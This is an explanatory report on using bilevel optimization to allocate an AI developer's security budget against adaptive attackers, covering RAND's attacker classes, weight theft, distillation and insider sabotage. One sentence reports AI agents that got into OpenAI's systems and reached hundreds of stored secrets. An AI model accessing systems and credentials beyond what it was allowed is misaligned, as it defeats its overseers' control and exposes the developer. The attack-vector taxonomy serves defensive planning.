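# Allocating AI Security Defenses Against Adaptive Attackers with Bilevel Optimization

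## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Bilevel optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for decisions whose outcome depends on how someone else responds. It is often used in security, where a defender with a limited budget chooses what to protect and an attacker sees some or all of that choice before picking a target. The goal is to find the protections that leave the defender best off after the attacker has responded. Operations researchers built many of these models for electricity grids and other physical infrastructure. Companies that develop advanced AI models now face a decision with the same structure.

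An AI developer has a fixed security budget of money and staff time to protect three groups of assets. Its model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Its training infrastructure is the computing clusters, code, data and credentials it uses to build models. Its deployment endpoints are the places where outsiders or software agents use a running model, such as an app or a programming interface.

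Attackers can see part of how a developer has spent its security budget. Any paying customer can probe an endpoint. Published safety documents list some controls and leave out others. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, redacts the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. A disgruntled employee knows far more than these documents reveal.

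### What an attacker gains

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, given its architecture and enough computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why this theft is so lucrative. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, as well as the cost of the research and data collection behind it. RAND put the computing cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring, and could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale, a danger listed in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

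An attacker inside the training infrastructure can spy on a training run or sabotage it. A spy can learn the techniques that make the next model better, and sometimes find a path to the weights. A saboteur tampers with the data or code so that the finished model works badly or does something its developer never intended. Anthropic's security goals cover sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as theft, and the company wants records thorough enough to show that no insider, outside attacker or AI model has interfered with training. Sabotage may be harder to notice than theft, since the developer still has everything it had before.

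An attacker at the endpoint uses the model without stealing its weights. Some attackers want to misuse it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Others want to imitate the model through distillation, in which a rival sends it large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An imitation is less valuable to an attacker than the weights, but the attacker can get it without breaking into anything.

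### When the attacker moves

An adaptive attacker changes targets or methods in response to defenses. A small example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a budget.

Suppose a developer can afford one protective measure this year. Theft of its weights would cost it $100 million, and a successful imitation of its model through the endpoint would cost it $60 million. Each attack succeeds half the time if the developer hasn't guarded against it and one time in ten if it has. The attacker has time for one attempt and wants to do as much damage as possible.

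The expected loss from an attack is the loss multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds, so an attempt on unguarded weights has an expected loss of $50 million. The attacker's best response is the attack that benefits the attacker most, given what the developer has guarded. The worst-case loss under a given defense is the largest expected loss from any attack available to the attacker.

| The developer guards | Expected loss from weight theft ($ million) | Expected loss from imitation ($ million) | Attacker's best response | Worst-case loss ($ million) |
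|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 30 | Steal the weights | 50 |
| The weights | 10 | 30 | Imitate the model | 30 |
| The endpoint | 50 | 6 | Steal the weights | 50 |

Guarding the weights cuts the expected loss from weight theft by $40 million. The measure would be worth that full amount against an attacker already committed to stealing the weights, but it is worth only $20 million against an adaptive attacker, who would switch to the endpoint. Guarding only the endpoint is worth nothing here, because the attacker would target the weights anyway. Worst-case loss is still an average over whether the attack succeeds, so a successful theft of guarded weights would cost the full $100 million.

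Developers already expect this kind of switch. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks describes a trend from attacks on the endpoint toward theft of the weights. Stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model through the interface, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive, as the security blog ai.rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Attackers can also switch methods within one group. Direct distillation may be fairly simple to stop, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, but a rival can buy conversations that third parties have had with the model, which is much harder to prevent. Some users also reach an endpoint outside the usual channels. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling vendors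 got hold of a key to some of Anthropic's strongest models, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The three groups also connect physically. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect model weights: training, research, internal use, the public interface, and installations on customers' premises. A less secure copy in any one of them defeats excellent protection in the others. Credentials also connect the groups. The AI agents that got into OpenAI's systems in 2026 reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Anthropic calls security "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link." That is nearly right, but in the example above both assets are equally weak, and the attacker chooses between them by what each is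 worth.

### Attacker classes and security levels

The most widely used description of who might attack an AI developer comes from the same 2024 report on weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
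- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Most of these attack methods are familiar to any security professional, and attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. Defending well against one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so spending more on stopping unauthorized code does nothing about a bribed engineer.

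RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The report also contains expert scores for how feasible each vector is for each class, which later serve as inputs to an allocation.

| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | What the matching security level adds |
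|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some security knowledge, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: standard cloud protections, multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: industry best practice everywhere; weights only on servers, under managed encryption keys |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3: tightly restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
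| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | SL5: a completely isolated network for weights outside production, eight independent layers |

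The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates. They have far less money, but they have access, and RAND judged that defending against either group takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A developer should also expect attacks from some classes more often than others. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of targets ever attract an OC5 operation.

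The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Any calculation that uses these levels therefore relies on judgments that are fairly solid for criminals and much shakier for states. The budgets in the table are also based on 2024 prices for skill. AI now lets attackers work faster and with fewer resources, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) documents from cases of misuse, so an OC2 budget probably buys more than it did.

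### Know-how is harder to contain than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) extended the framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Of the three groups, they belong mostly to the training infrastructure, because they are found in code, internal documents and experiments, though researchers also know them.

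The size of a frontier model's weights helps protect them. They run to terabytes, so a developer can keep them on a few servers and cap the rate at which data leaves. An insight, by contrast, can be a few lines of pseudocode. Participants in the researchers' workshop pointed out that the transformer's attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough that someone could have leaked it in an overheard phone call. The 2026 list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including drawing insights out of people in conversation, former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, including staff who say too much at a conference.

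The main way to protect insights is compartmentalization, or dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete piece of it. At the second of the five insight security levels, this is an informal need-to-know habit. At the fourth, developers separate compartments cryptographically and restrict staff travel, and at the fifth, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments. These measures heavily burden a research organization because they affect everyone's working day, whereas weight security can concentrate on a few servers.

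Stolen weights and insights are also useful to different attackers. Anyone who can afford to run the weights can use them immediately. An insight improves every later model its holder trains, but only if the holder has the computing power, data and engineers to train one. A criminal group without a cluster would rather have the weights or, failing that, a way around the safeguards at the endpoint. A rival laboratory might prefer the insight. The value a developer assigns to each asset therefore depends on which attacker it has in mind.

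### Where protection stands

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, and that protection varies across the industry. No such theft appears to have come to light in the year since. However, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

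The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by such attackers mostly go undiscovered for years.

Anthropic has published more than most developers about its own security. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted the ASL-3 standard, whose security half aims to protect model weights from non-state attackers. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) keeps that scope. As ai.rud.is summarizes it, the protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together new zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher bar. It lists ten controls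 on its weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access, but redacts its caveats on six of them without saying which.

This is roughly SL3 on the RAND scale, though it falls short of that level on insiders, and it is clearly below SL4. The comparison is rough because ASL-3 and SL3 are separate standards despite their similar names. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its competitors, but its verdict fits RAND's 2024 view that nobody could use off-the-shelf tools to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The company recommends stronger security than it has reached. Version 3 of its safety policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, as thezvi notes in the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since its first release, and version 3.4 has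 been in force since July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2023).

Progress beyond the present level looks slow. Anthropic plans a broad hardening of its internal systems by July 2027, but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers because attackers keep adapting. It expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may target it one day. It also doubts that isolated networks, which SL5 depends on, are feasible in the next year or two. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed some of that summer's incidents partly to a failure of its own operational security, so not all its recent troubles have come from strong opponents.

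Other developers have made voluntary commitments too. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether self-regulation is enough. They expected it to leave security uneven across the industry.

A developer that wants to improve on this gets limited help from the levels in dividing its budget. RAND generally advises putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before paying for the next, since costs rise steeply from level to level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately do not rank the measures within a level, and they note that a developer might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Neither report sets levels for misuse through the endpoint, because both deal with theft. The experts behind the 2024 levels also agreed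 more on which measures belong at each level than on which ones contribute most to security. The levels therefore don't show how far each extra dollar lowers an attacker's chance of success on each route, or which route the attacker would take next, and a developer needs both to allocate its budget.

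## How a bilevel model places the attacker's problem inside the defender's

The simplest bilevel model of a defender and an attacker is:

minimize over x in X [ maximize over y in Y(x) of L(x, y) ]

Here x is the defender's choice of protections, with a 1 for each one it buys and a 0 for each one it leaves out. X is the set of choices that fit the budget. The attacker chooses an attack y from Y(x), the set of attacks still possible once the defender has chosen x. L(x, y) is the defender's expected loss from attack y under protections x.

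For each affordable x, the inner maximization finds the most harmful attack, which gives the worst-case loss under x. The outer minimization then picks the x with the smallest worst-case loss. In the earlier example of a developer that can afford one measure, the inner step produces the table's worst-case column, and the outer step picks guarding the weights because it has the smallest entry.

This form is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. A more general version gives the attacker a separate goal:

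minimize F(x, y) subject to x in X and y in S(x)

F is the defender's loss, and S(x) is the set of the attacker's best responses to x. The constraint "y in S(x)" contains the attacker's optimization problem, which makes the defender's problem a bilevel program. The idea goes back to the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it and responds. Bracken and McGill wrote it as a mathematical program in 1973 (Zhu and Boedecker, *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, 2026).

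Infrastructure defenders have mostly used the zero-sum form. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, saw little use in the general form, because analysts would have to infer the attacker's true aims from expert beliefs that nobody can validate. The zero-sum form also guarantees a limit on the loss, because an attacker with different aims must still choose an attack in Y(x), and none of those attacks causes more than the worst-case loss. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, note that the defense may then do better than predicted. However, a defender may spend money to stop attacks that nobody wants to carry out.

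### Three models with different orders of play

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, set out three models whose similar names make them easy to confuse. The models differ in who moves and in what order. In the table, z is how the defender runs the system after an attack.

| Model | Order of moves | Form | What the solution is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker-defender | Attacker, then operator | max over y, min over z | The most damaging attack on the system as it stands |
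| Defender-attacker | Defender, then attacker | min over x, max over y | The best protections when the loss from each target is known in advance |
| Defender-attacker-defender | Defender, attacker, then operator | min over x, max over y, min over z | The best protections when the loss depends on how well the operator copes |

In an attacker-defender model, the attacker moves first and the defender responds, but neither decides what protection to buy. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that "system operator" would be more accurate than "defender". Their simplest example is a crude-oil pipeline network. The attacker has enough squads to cut a few segments, and the operator then reroutes the oil as cheaply as possible and pays a penalty for any unmet demand. The solution identifies the segments that matter most when attacked together. The model doesn't divide a defense budget, but an analyst can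 use it to test a proposed defense.

A defender-attacker model divides a budget but doesn't represent how the system operates. Each target has a fixed value, and the loss is the total value of the targets the attacker hits. The trilevel defender-attacker-defender model combines the defender-attacker and attacker-defender models.

An example from Alderson and colleagues shows why the third level can matter. They modeled the seven bridges of the old city of Königsberg with 7,600 travelers, who need 37.6 minutes on average when every bridge is open. Destroying the most important bridge adds only 9.2 minutes, because people find other routes, but destroying the worst pair adds 44.5. No list of separate bridge values could have predicted the damage from losing that pair.

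An AI developer can respond to some attacks after they happen but not to others. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a defender-attacker model loses little accuracy by assigning their theft a fixed value. If a saboteur takes down a computing cluster, though, the developer may be able to move a training run elsewhere, and the loss depends on its spare capacity. The model then needs a third level for the developer's response, or at least a loss estimate that already includes the move.

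### The subway example

Brown and colleagues illustrate the defender-attacker model with a city that must protect its subway stations. The attacker has b teams, each sent to a different station, and the city has m guard teams. A guarded station is invulnerable, and the attacker values each station as much as the city does. Brown and colleagues state the problem only in symbols, so this section uses an invented example with two guard teams and four stations worth 10, 8, 6 and 5.

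Two teams can cover four stations in six ways.

| Stations guarded | Stations left open | Loss from one attack | Loss from two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 6, 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 and 6 | 8, 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 10 and 5 | 8, 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 and 6 | 10, 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 and 5 | 10, 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 and 5 | 10, 8 | 10 | 18 |

Guarding the two most valuable stations is best in both columns, and it would be best for any number of attacks. If the city guards one station while leaving a more valuable one open, moving the guard to the more valuable station replaces a larger open target with a smaller one, so the attacker can never gain. Repeating such moves leaves the most valuable stations guarded.

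So in this case the city could have sorted its stations by value and skipped the optimization. This shortcut works because each station takes one team to guard, guarding a station prevents its whole loss, and the losses add up. It can fail if any of these conditions changes.

| Change to the example | Number of attacks | Loss when guarding from the top down | Loss under the best defense |
|---|---|---|---|
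| The largest station needs both teams | 3 | Guard the 10: 8 + 6 + 5 = 19 | Guard the 8 and the 6: 10 + 5 = 15 |
| One team can cover the 6 and the 5 together | 2 | Guard the 10 and the 8: 6 + 5 = 11 | Guard the 10 and the pair: 8 |
| A team at the largest station only cuts its loss from 10 to 8 | 3 | Guard the 10 and the 8: 8 + 6 + 5 = 19 | Guard the 8 and the 6: 10 + 5 = 15 |

The number of attacks matters too. Against a single attack, guarding the largest stations first is still right in all three cases, because leaving the largest one open means losing 10. An AI developer faces all three changes, since its measures differ greatly in cost, few stop an attack completely, and a control on credentials can protect the weights, the training code and the endpoint together.

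### Turning two problems into one

Checking every defense is easy with four stations, but with 100 stations and 20 guard teams there are more than 10^20 possible defenses, and each needs its own calculation of the attacker's best response. The standard solution is to rewrite the attacker's problem as a minimization, like the defender's, so that a solver can treat the two problems as one.

Fix the city's defense x for a moment. Let cₖ be the value of station k, and let yₖ be 1 if the attacker hits it and 0 if not. The attacker's problem is:

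maximize Σ cₖ(1 − xₖ)yₖ subject to Σ yₖ = b and 0 ≤ yₖ ≤ 1

This is a linear program, meaning that the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. It allows the attacker to send half a team to a station, but some best plan uses only whole teams, because half a team is always at least as useful at the best station that still has room for it.

Every linear program has a dual. The dual of a maximization problem minimizes a provable upper bound on the maximum. For the subway, the bound uses a value λ, counted once per attack team, and an extra amount μₖ ≥ 0 for each station, chosen so that λ + μₖ ≥ cₖ(1 − xₖ) at every station. Each station the attacker hits then yields at most λ + μₖ. The attacker hits b stations, each at most once, so the total gain is at most b·λ + Σμₖ.

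Any prices that meet the conditions give a valid ceiling, though some are needlessly high. The theorem of strong duality states that the lowest ceiling equals the attacker's best total exactly. The city can therefore replace "the most the attacker can gain" with "the lowest ceiling on the attacker's gain", which is a minimization. The city was already minimizing over x, so the two steps merge:

minimize b·λ + Σμₖ

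subject to λ + μₖ ≥ cₖ(1 − xₖ) and μₖ ≥ 0 for every station k

with Σxₖ = m and every xₖ equal to 0 or 1

Eliminating the attacker's variables leaves a mixed-integer linear program, an ordinary optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial software routinely solves such problems.

The results match the first table. If the city guards the 10 and the 8, the conditions are λ + μ₃ ≥ 6 and λ + μ₄ ≥ 5, and the guarded stations add no conditions. Setting λ = 5, μ₃ = 1 and the other surcharges to 0 gives a ceiling of 5 + 1 = 6 for one attack and 2·5 + 1 = 11 for two. If the city guards the 10 and the 6 instead, the conditions are λ + μ₂ ≥ 8 and λ + μ₄ ≥ 5. The best prices are then λ = 5 and μ₂ = 3, which give ceilings of 8 for one attack and 13 for two.

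Two variations extend the method beyond lists of targets. In the pipeline model, an attack removes a segment's capacity, and taking the dual directly multiplies the attack variable by a dual variable, which makes the problem nonlinear. Brown and colleagues avoid this by leaving the capacity in place and penalizing the operator for using a damaged segment, with a penalty high enough that using it is never worthwhile. The penalty should be only just high enough, because a larger one makes the problem harder to solve.

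The second variation covers attack routes, the sequences of steps that lead an attacker to an asset. Brown and colleagues modeled a person trying to cross a border unseen, with a probability of escaping detection on each stretch of the way. If detections on different stretches are independent, the chance of crossing unseen is the product of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so choosing the best route becomes a shortest-path problem on a network. This is a linear program with whole-number solutions, so the dual can be used as before. Stealing model weights is similar, since the thief usually has to get past several controls in turn. But independence is more doubtful there, because one stolen administrator account may defeat several controls at once.

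### When the attacker's problem is not linear

The dual gives the right answer only if the linear version of the attacker's problem is accurate. If an attacker has a budget of $10 million and each attack costs $6 million, the attacker can afford only one, but the linear version allows one and two-thirds and overstates the loss. Brown and colleagues list three ways to handle this. An analyst can accept the fractions as an approximation, show that the best solution uses whole numbers anyway, or use special methods that keep the whole-number restriction.

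The most useful of these methods is decomposition, which alternates between proposing a defense and finding the worst attack on it. The solver keeps a list of the attacks found so far:

1. Find the worst attack on the current defense. The loss it causes is an upper bound on the best achievable loss, since the defender can always fall back on this defense.
2. Add the attack to the list, as a constraint that the defender's loss must be at least what this attack would cause.
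3. Find the defense that does best against the attacks on the list. Its loss is a lower bound, because a real attacker may have other options too.
4. Stop if the two bounds meet. Otherwise go back to the first step with the new defense.

In the subway example with one attack, this takes three rounds.

| Round | Defense proposed | Worst attack | Upper bound | Constraint added (t is the city's loss) | Lower bound afterward |
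|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The 10 | 10 | t ≥ 10(1 − x₁) | 0 |
| 2 | The 10 and the 5 | The 8 | 8 | t ≥ 8(1 − x₂) | 0 |
| 3 | The 10 and the 8 | The 6 | 6 | t ≥ 6(1 − x₃) | 6 |

After the third round, two teams can't cover all three stations on the list, so the city must lose at least 6. It already has a defense that limits the loss to exactly 6. The solver never had to consider an attack on the smallest station. In large problems, most of the reduction in computation comes from leaving out such attacks, because usually only a small share of the possible attacks is ever added to the list.

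Alderson and colleagues use the same scheme for trilevel models, where the loss from each listed attack also depends on how the operator responds. Their master problem (step 3) therefore contains a separate copy of the operator's decisions for every attack on the list. Step 1 becomes an attacker-defender problem, which is itself bilevel. They also found that a solver that finds only a nearly worst attack may return one already on the list, which makes the procedure cycle. To prevent this, they add constraints that force the solver to find a new attack. *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026) applies the alternating scheme to cyberattacks on hospitals.

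In *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021) simplified the constraints. For each attack, their constraint starts with the full damage and subtracts an amount for every attacked asset that the defender has protected. They proved that this amount never needs to exceed the extra damage an attack on that asset can cause. The solver can then work with the defender's variables alone, without a copy of the operator's problem for each attack. The method also works when the operator's decisions are whole numbers, which most earlier exact methods could not handle.

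### How optimality conditions can miss the worst attack

If the two parties have different goals, the dual alone is not enough, because the defender needs to know which attack the attacker chooses as well as how much the attacker gains. The usual approach is to replace the attacker's problem with its optimality conditions, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Roughly, a plan meets these conditions when no small change to it would benefit the attacker. If the attacker's problem is convex, any such plan is the best one overall, so the replacement is exact under mild technical conditions.

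If the attacker's problem isn't convex, replacing it with its optimality conditions can fail badly. For example, an attacker might be deciding how long to stay inside a network. A one-day raid is worth 3. Staying a little longer mostly raises the risk of discovery, so the expected gain falls to a low of 1. After a month the attacker reaches the weights, and the gain peaks at 9. The gain curve is flat at both peaks and at the low point, so all three meet the optimality conditions. The solver can use any of them, and it picks the low point because that minimizes the defender's loss. It then reports a worst-case loss of 1 for a defense that would lose 9.

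*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) warns about such false responses, and *Pooling problems under perfect and imperfect competition* (2021) gives a small worked example in which the conditions accept points that are not best responses. The error is worse here than in most engineering problems because the solver selects, from all the false responses, the one most favorable to the defender.

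Kim, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Power Systems*, describe a different failure in attacker-defender models. An attack may be so severe that the operator has no workable way to run the system afterward. The analyst most needs to find such an attack, but the combined model excludes it because no operator response meets the optimality conditions. Kim, Wright and colleagues therefore solve the operator's problem directly for each attack. Brown and colleagues avoid the failure by making sure the operator always has some response, such as leaving demand unmet at a high penalty.

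Even a correct formulation can produce a wrong answer, because solvers satisfy constraints only to within a small tolerance. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) gives a nonconvex example where this puts the computed answer arbitrarily far from the true one, and recommends checking the result afterward. For a security budget, this means holding the recommended defense fixed and searching again for the worst attack on it, using a method that doesn't depend on the optimality conditions.

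### Ties

Sometimes several attacks are equally good for the attacker but not equally bad for the defender. Suppose two unguarded stations are each worth 6 to the attacker, but the city would lose 6 at one and 9 at the other. The optimistic version of a bilevel program assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor, for a loss of 6. The pessimistic version assumes that the attacker breaks it against the defender, for a loss of 9. Ties don't matter in a zero-sum model, because attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

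Ties between the attacker's best options matter a great deal once the attacker's and defender's goals differ, and they are common. A defender with divisible resources tends to create them deliberately, adding protection to the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the next one. The pessimistic version of the model, which assumes the attacker breaks ties against the defender, is more cautious, since an attacker has no reason to be helpful. Most software uses the optimistic version, which assumes the opposite, because it is easier. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, explain that the optimistic version reduces to a single problem under suitable conditions, whereas the pessimistic one is effectively a three-level task. The pessimistic version also needs stronger assumptions to guarantee that a best defense exists. That difficulty goes away when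 the defender chooses from a finite list of measures, as *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves for its own game.

### What solvers can handle

Evaluating one defense is often easy, but finding the best one is hard. In the intrusion-detection game just mentioned, a computer can find the attacker's best response to any given defense in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the best defense is NP-hard under either tie-breaking rule, so no known method is fast on every instance. Trilevel models can be harder still. Leitner and colleagues note that if the problem of running the damaged system is itself NP-hard, the attacker's problem can belong to a class that theorists believe lies beyond NP.

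These results describe the worst instances, and the problem size that solvers can handle in practice depends heavily on structure. *Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) tests general-purpose methods on problems where both parties make whole-number choices under limited budgets. The experiments left out instances with only 50 first-level variables because they were too difficult. Leitner and colleagues, using a specialized method, found exact solutions to a shortest-path problem with 330,386 nodes and 1,202,458 links. An AI developer choosing among a few dozen security measures has a problem near the size limit of the general-purpose tests. If the developer's model of the attacker is a linear program, as in the subway example, a problem of that size should be easy to solve.

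Until recently, using these methods also took considerable expertise, because an analyst had to derive the dual or the optimality conditions by hand. In October 2026, Zhu and Boedecker published BLVPY, a free Python package that automates this step. The user writes the defender's and the attacker's problems in a few lines each. BLVPY accepts the attacker's problem only if it can verify that the problem is convex, and then replaces it with its optimality conditions. One of these conditions requires certain products of variables to be exactly zero, and ordinary solvers tend to fail on it. BLVPY therefore first allows a gap of 0.1 and then shrinks it in steps to one millionth, starting each step from the previous solution.

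One demonstration is a security game in which the defender divides a limited amount of protection among several targets, and the attacker's payoffs differ from the defender's losses. On a randomly generated instance, the computed allocation cut the defender's expected loss by about 80 percent compared with spreading protection evenly.

If the technical conditions hold, the attacker's response in the package's final answer is within the stated gap of the attacker's best. But the defense is not guaranteed to be the best available, because the combined problem is not convex and the solver may stop at a local optimum. Running the solver from several starting points helps. The package also assumes that an attacker with several equally good options picks the one best for the defender. It treats the defender's choices as continuous quantities, so it suits dividing staff hours among tasks better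 than deciding whether to buy a particular system.

Its authors suggest solving the attacker's problem again with the defense held fixed, and the package has a function for this. A developer using it for security should also search the attacker's tied best responses for the one that causes the defender the largest loss. In the subway city with the two tied stations, that would raise the reported loss from 6 to 9.

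## Ranking assets by risk compared with anticipating the attacker's response

Few organizations solve a bilevel program before they spend a security budget. A more common method is to score each asset by its risk and fund protection for the highest-scoring assets first. American policy has encouraged this method. According to *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014), a presidential directive of December 2003 called for risk-based strategies to set investment priorities, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote that guidance into its national infrastructure plan in 2006.

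The usual score multiplies three estimates:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks the asset, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. In the invented example below, planners expect one attack this year on one of three targets in a region.

| Target | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence ($ million) | Risk score ($ million) |
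|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 |
| Rail hub | 0.3 | 0.5 | 90 | 13.5 |
| Airport | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80 | 4 |

The scores add up to an expected loss of $47.5 million. Suppose the region can afford to cut the vulnerability of one target to 0.1. It picks the port, whose score falls to 6, and the total falls to $23.5 million. By this calculation, the measure saves $24 million.

### Where the score goes wrong

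The $24 million saving is right only if the threat column stays the same after the port is better protected. If all of the port's would-be attackers switch to the rail hub, the threat to the hub rises to 0.9, the expected loss is $44.5 million, and the measure saves $3 million. If only a fraction s of them switch, the saving is 24 − 21s million dollars.

Attackers' switching between targets can change the decision as well as the estimate. Suppose the same money could instead cut vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.4 at all three targets. That saves $9.5 million and gives attackers no reason to move, because every target becomes less attractive by the same proportion. A planner who assumes threats are fixed would choose to protect the port, but the broad measure is better if more than about 69 percent of the port's attackers would switch.

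The vulnerability column is also a problem because an attack's chance of success depends on who carries it out. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical record of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
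| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks succeed about twice as often as type A attacks in both groups. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because nearly all the elite attackers used it. A defender who has only the bottom row would conclude that type A is four times as likely to succeed, and would defend against it. If the new defenses push attackers toward type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

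Attackers can also choose when to attack. A checkpoint might miss nine in ten intruders on the one day in ten when it is short of staff, and one in ten on other days. Its average vulnerability would be 18 percent, but an attacker who waited for a short-staffed day would succeed 90 percent of the time. Brown and Cox make the general point that the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" depends on how patient the attacker is, and the formula has no term for patience.

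An attacker who learns the scores can also use them to choose an attack. Brown and Cox imagine one who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker then carries out the middle one, so any ranking the experts produce becomes wrong once this attacker reads it.

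### Why the best plan may not follow a list

Better scores could reduce some of these problems. For instance, a planner could rank measures by risk reduction per dollar instead of ranking assets by risk. Brown and colleagues (2006) raise an objection that applies to any ranked list. Funding from the top adds one asset at a time, so the plan for n + 1 assets always contains the plan for n. But the best set of n + 1 assets may not overlap at all with the best set of n.

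Their example is a town that buys bomb-disposal trucks. With money for one truck and one garage, the town would put the garage in the most central place. With money for two, it would choose two completely different places, because that gives a shorter average response time.

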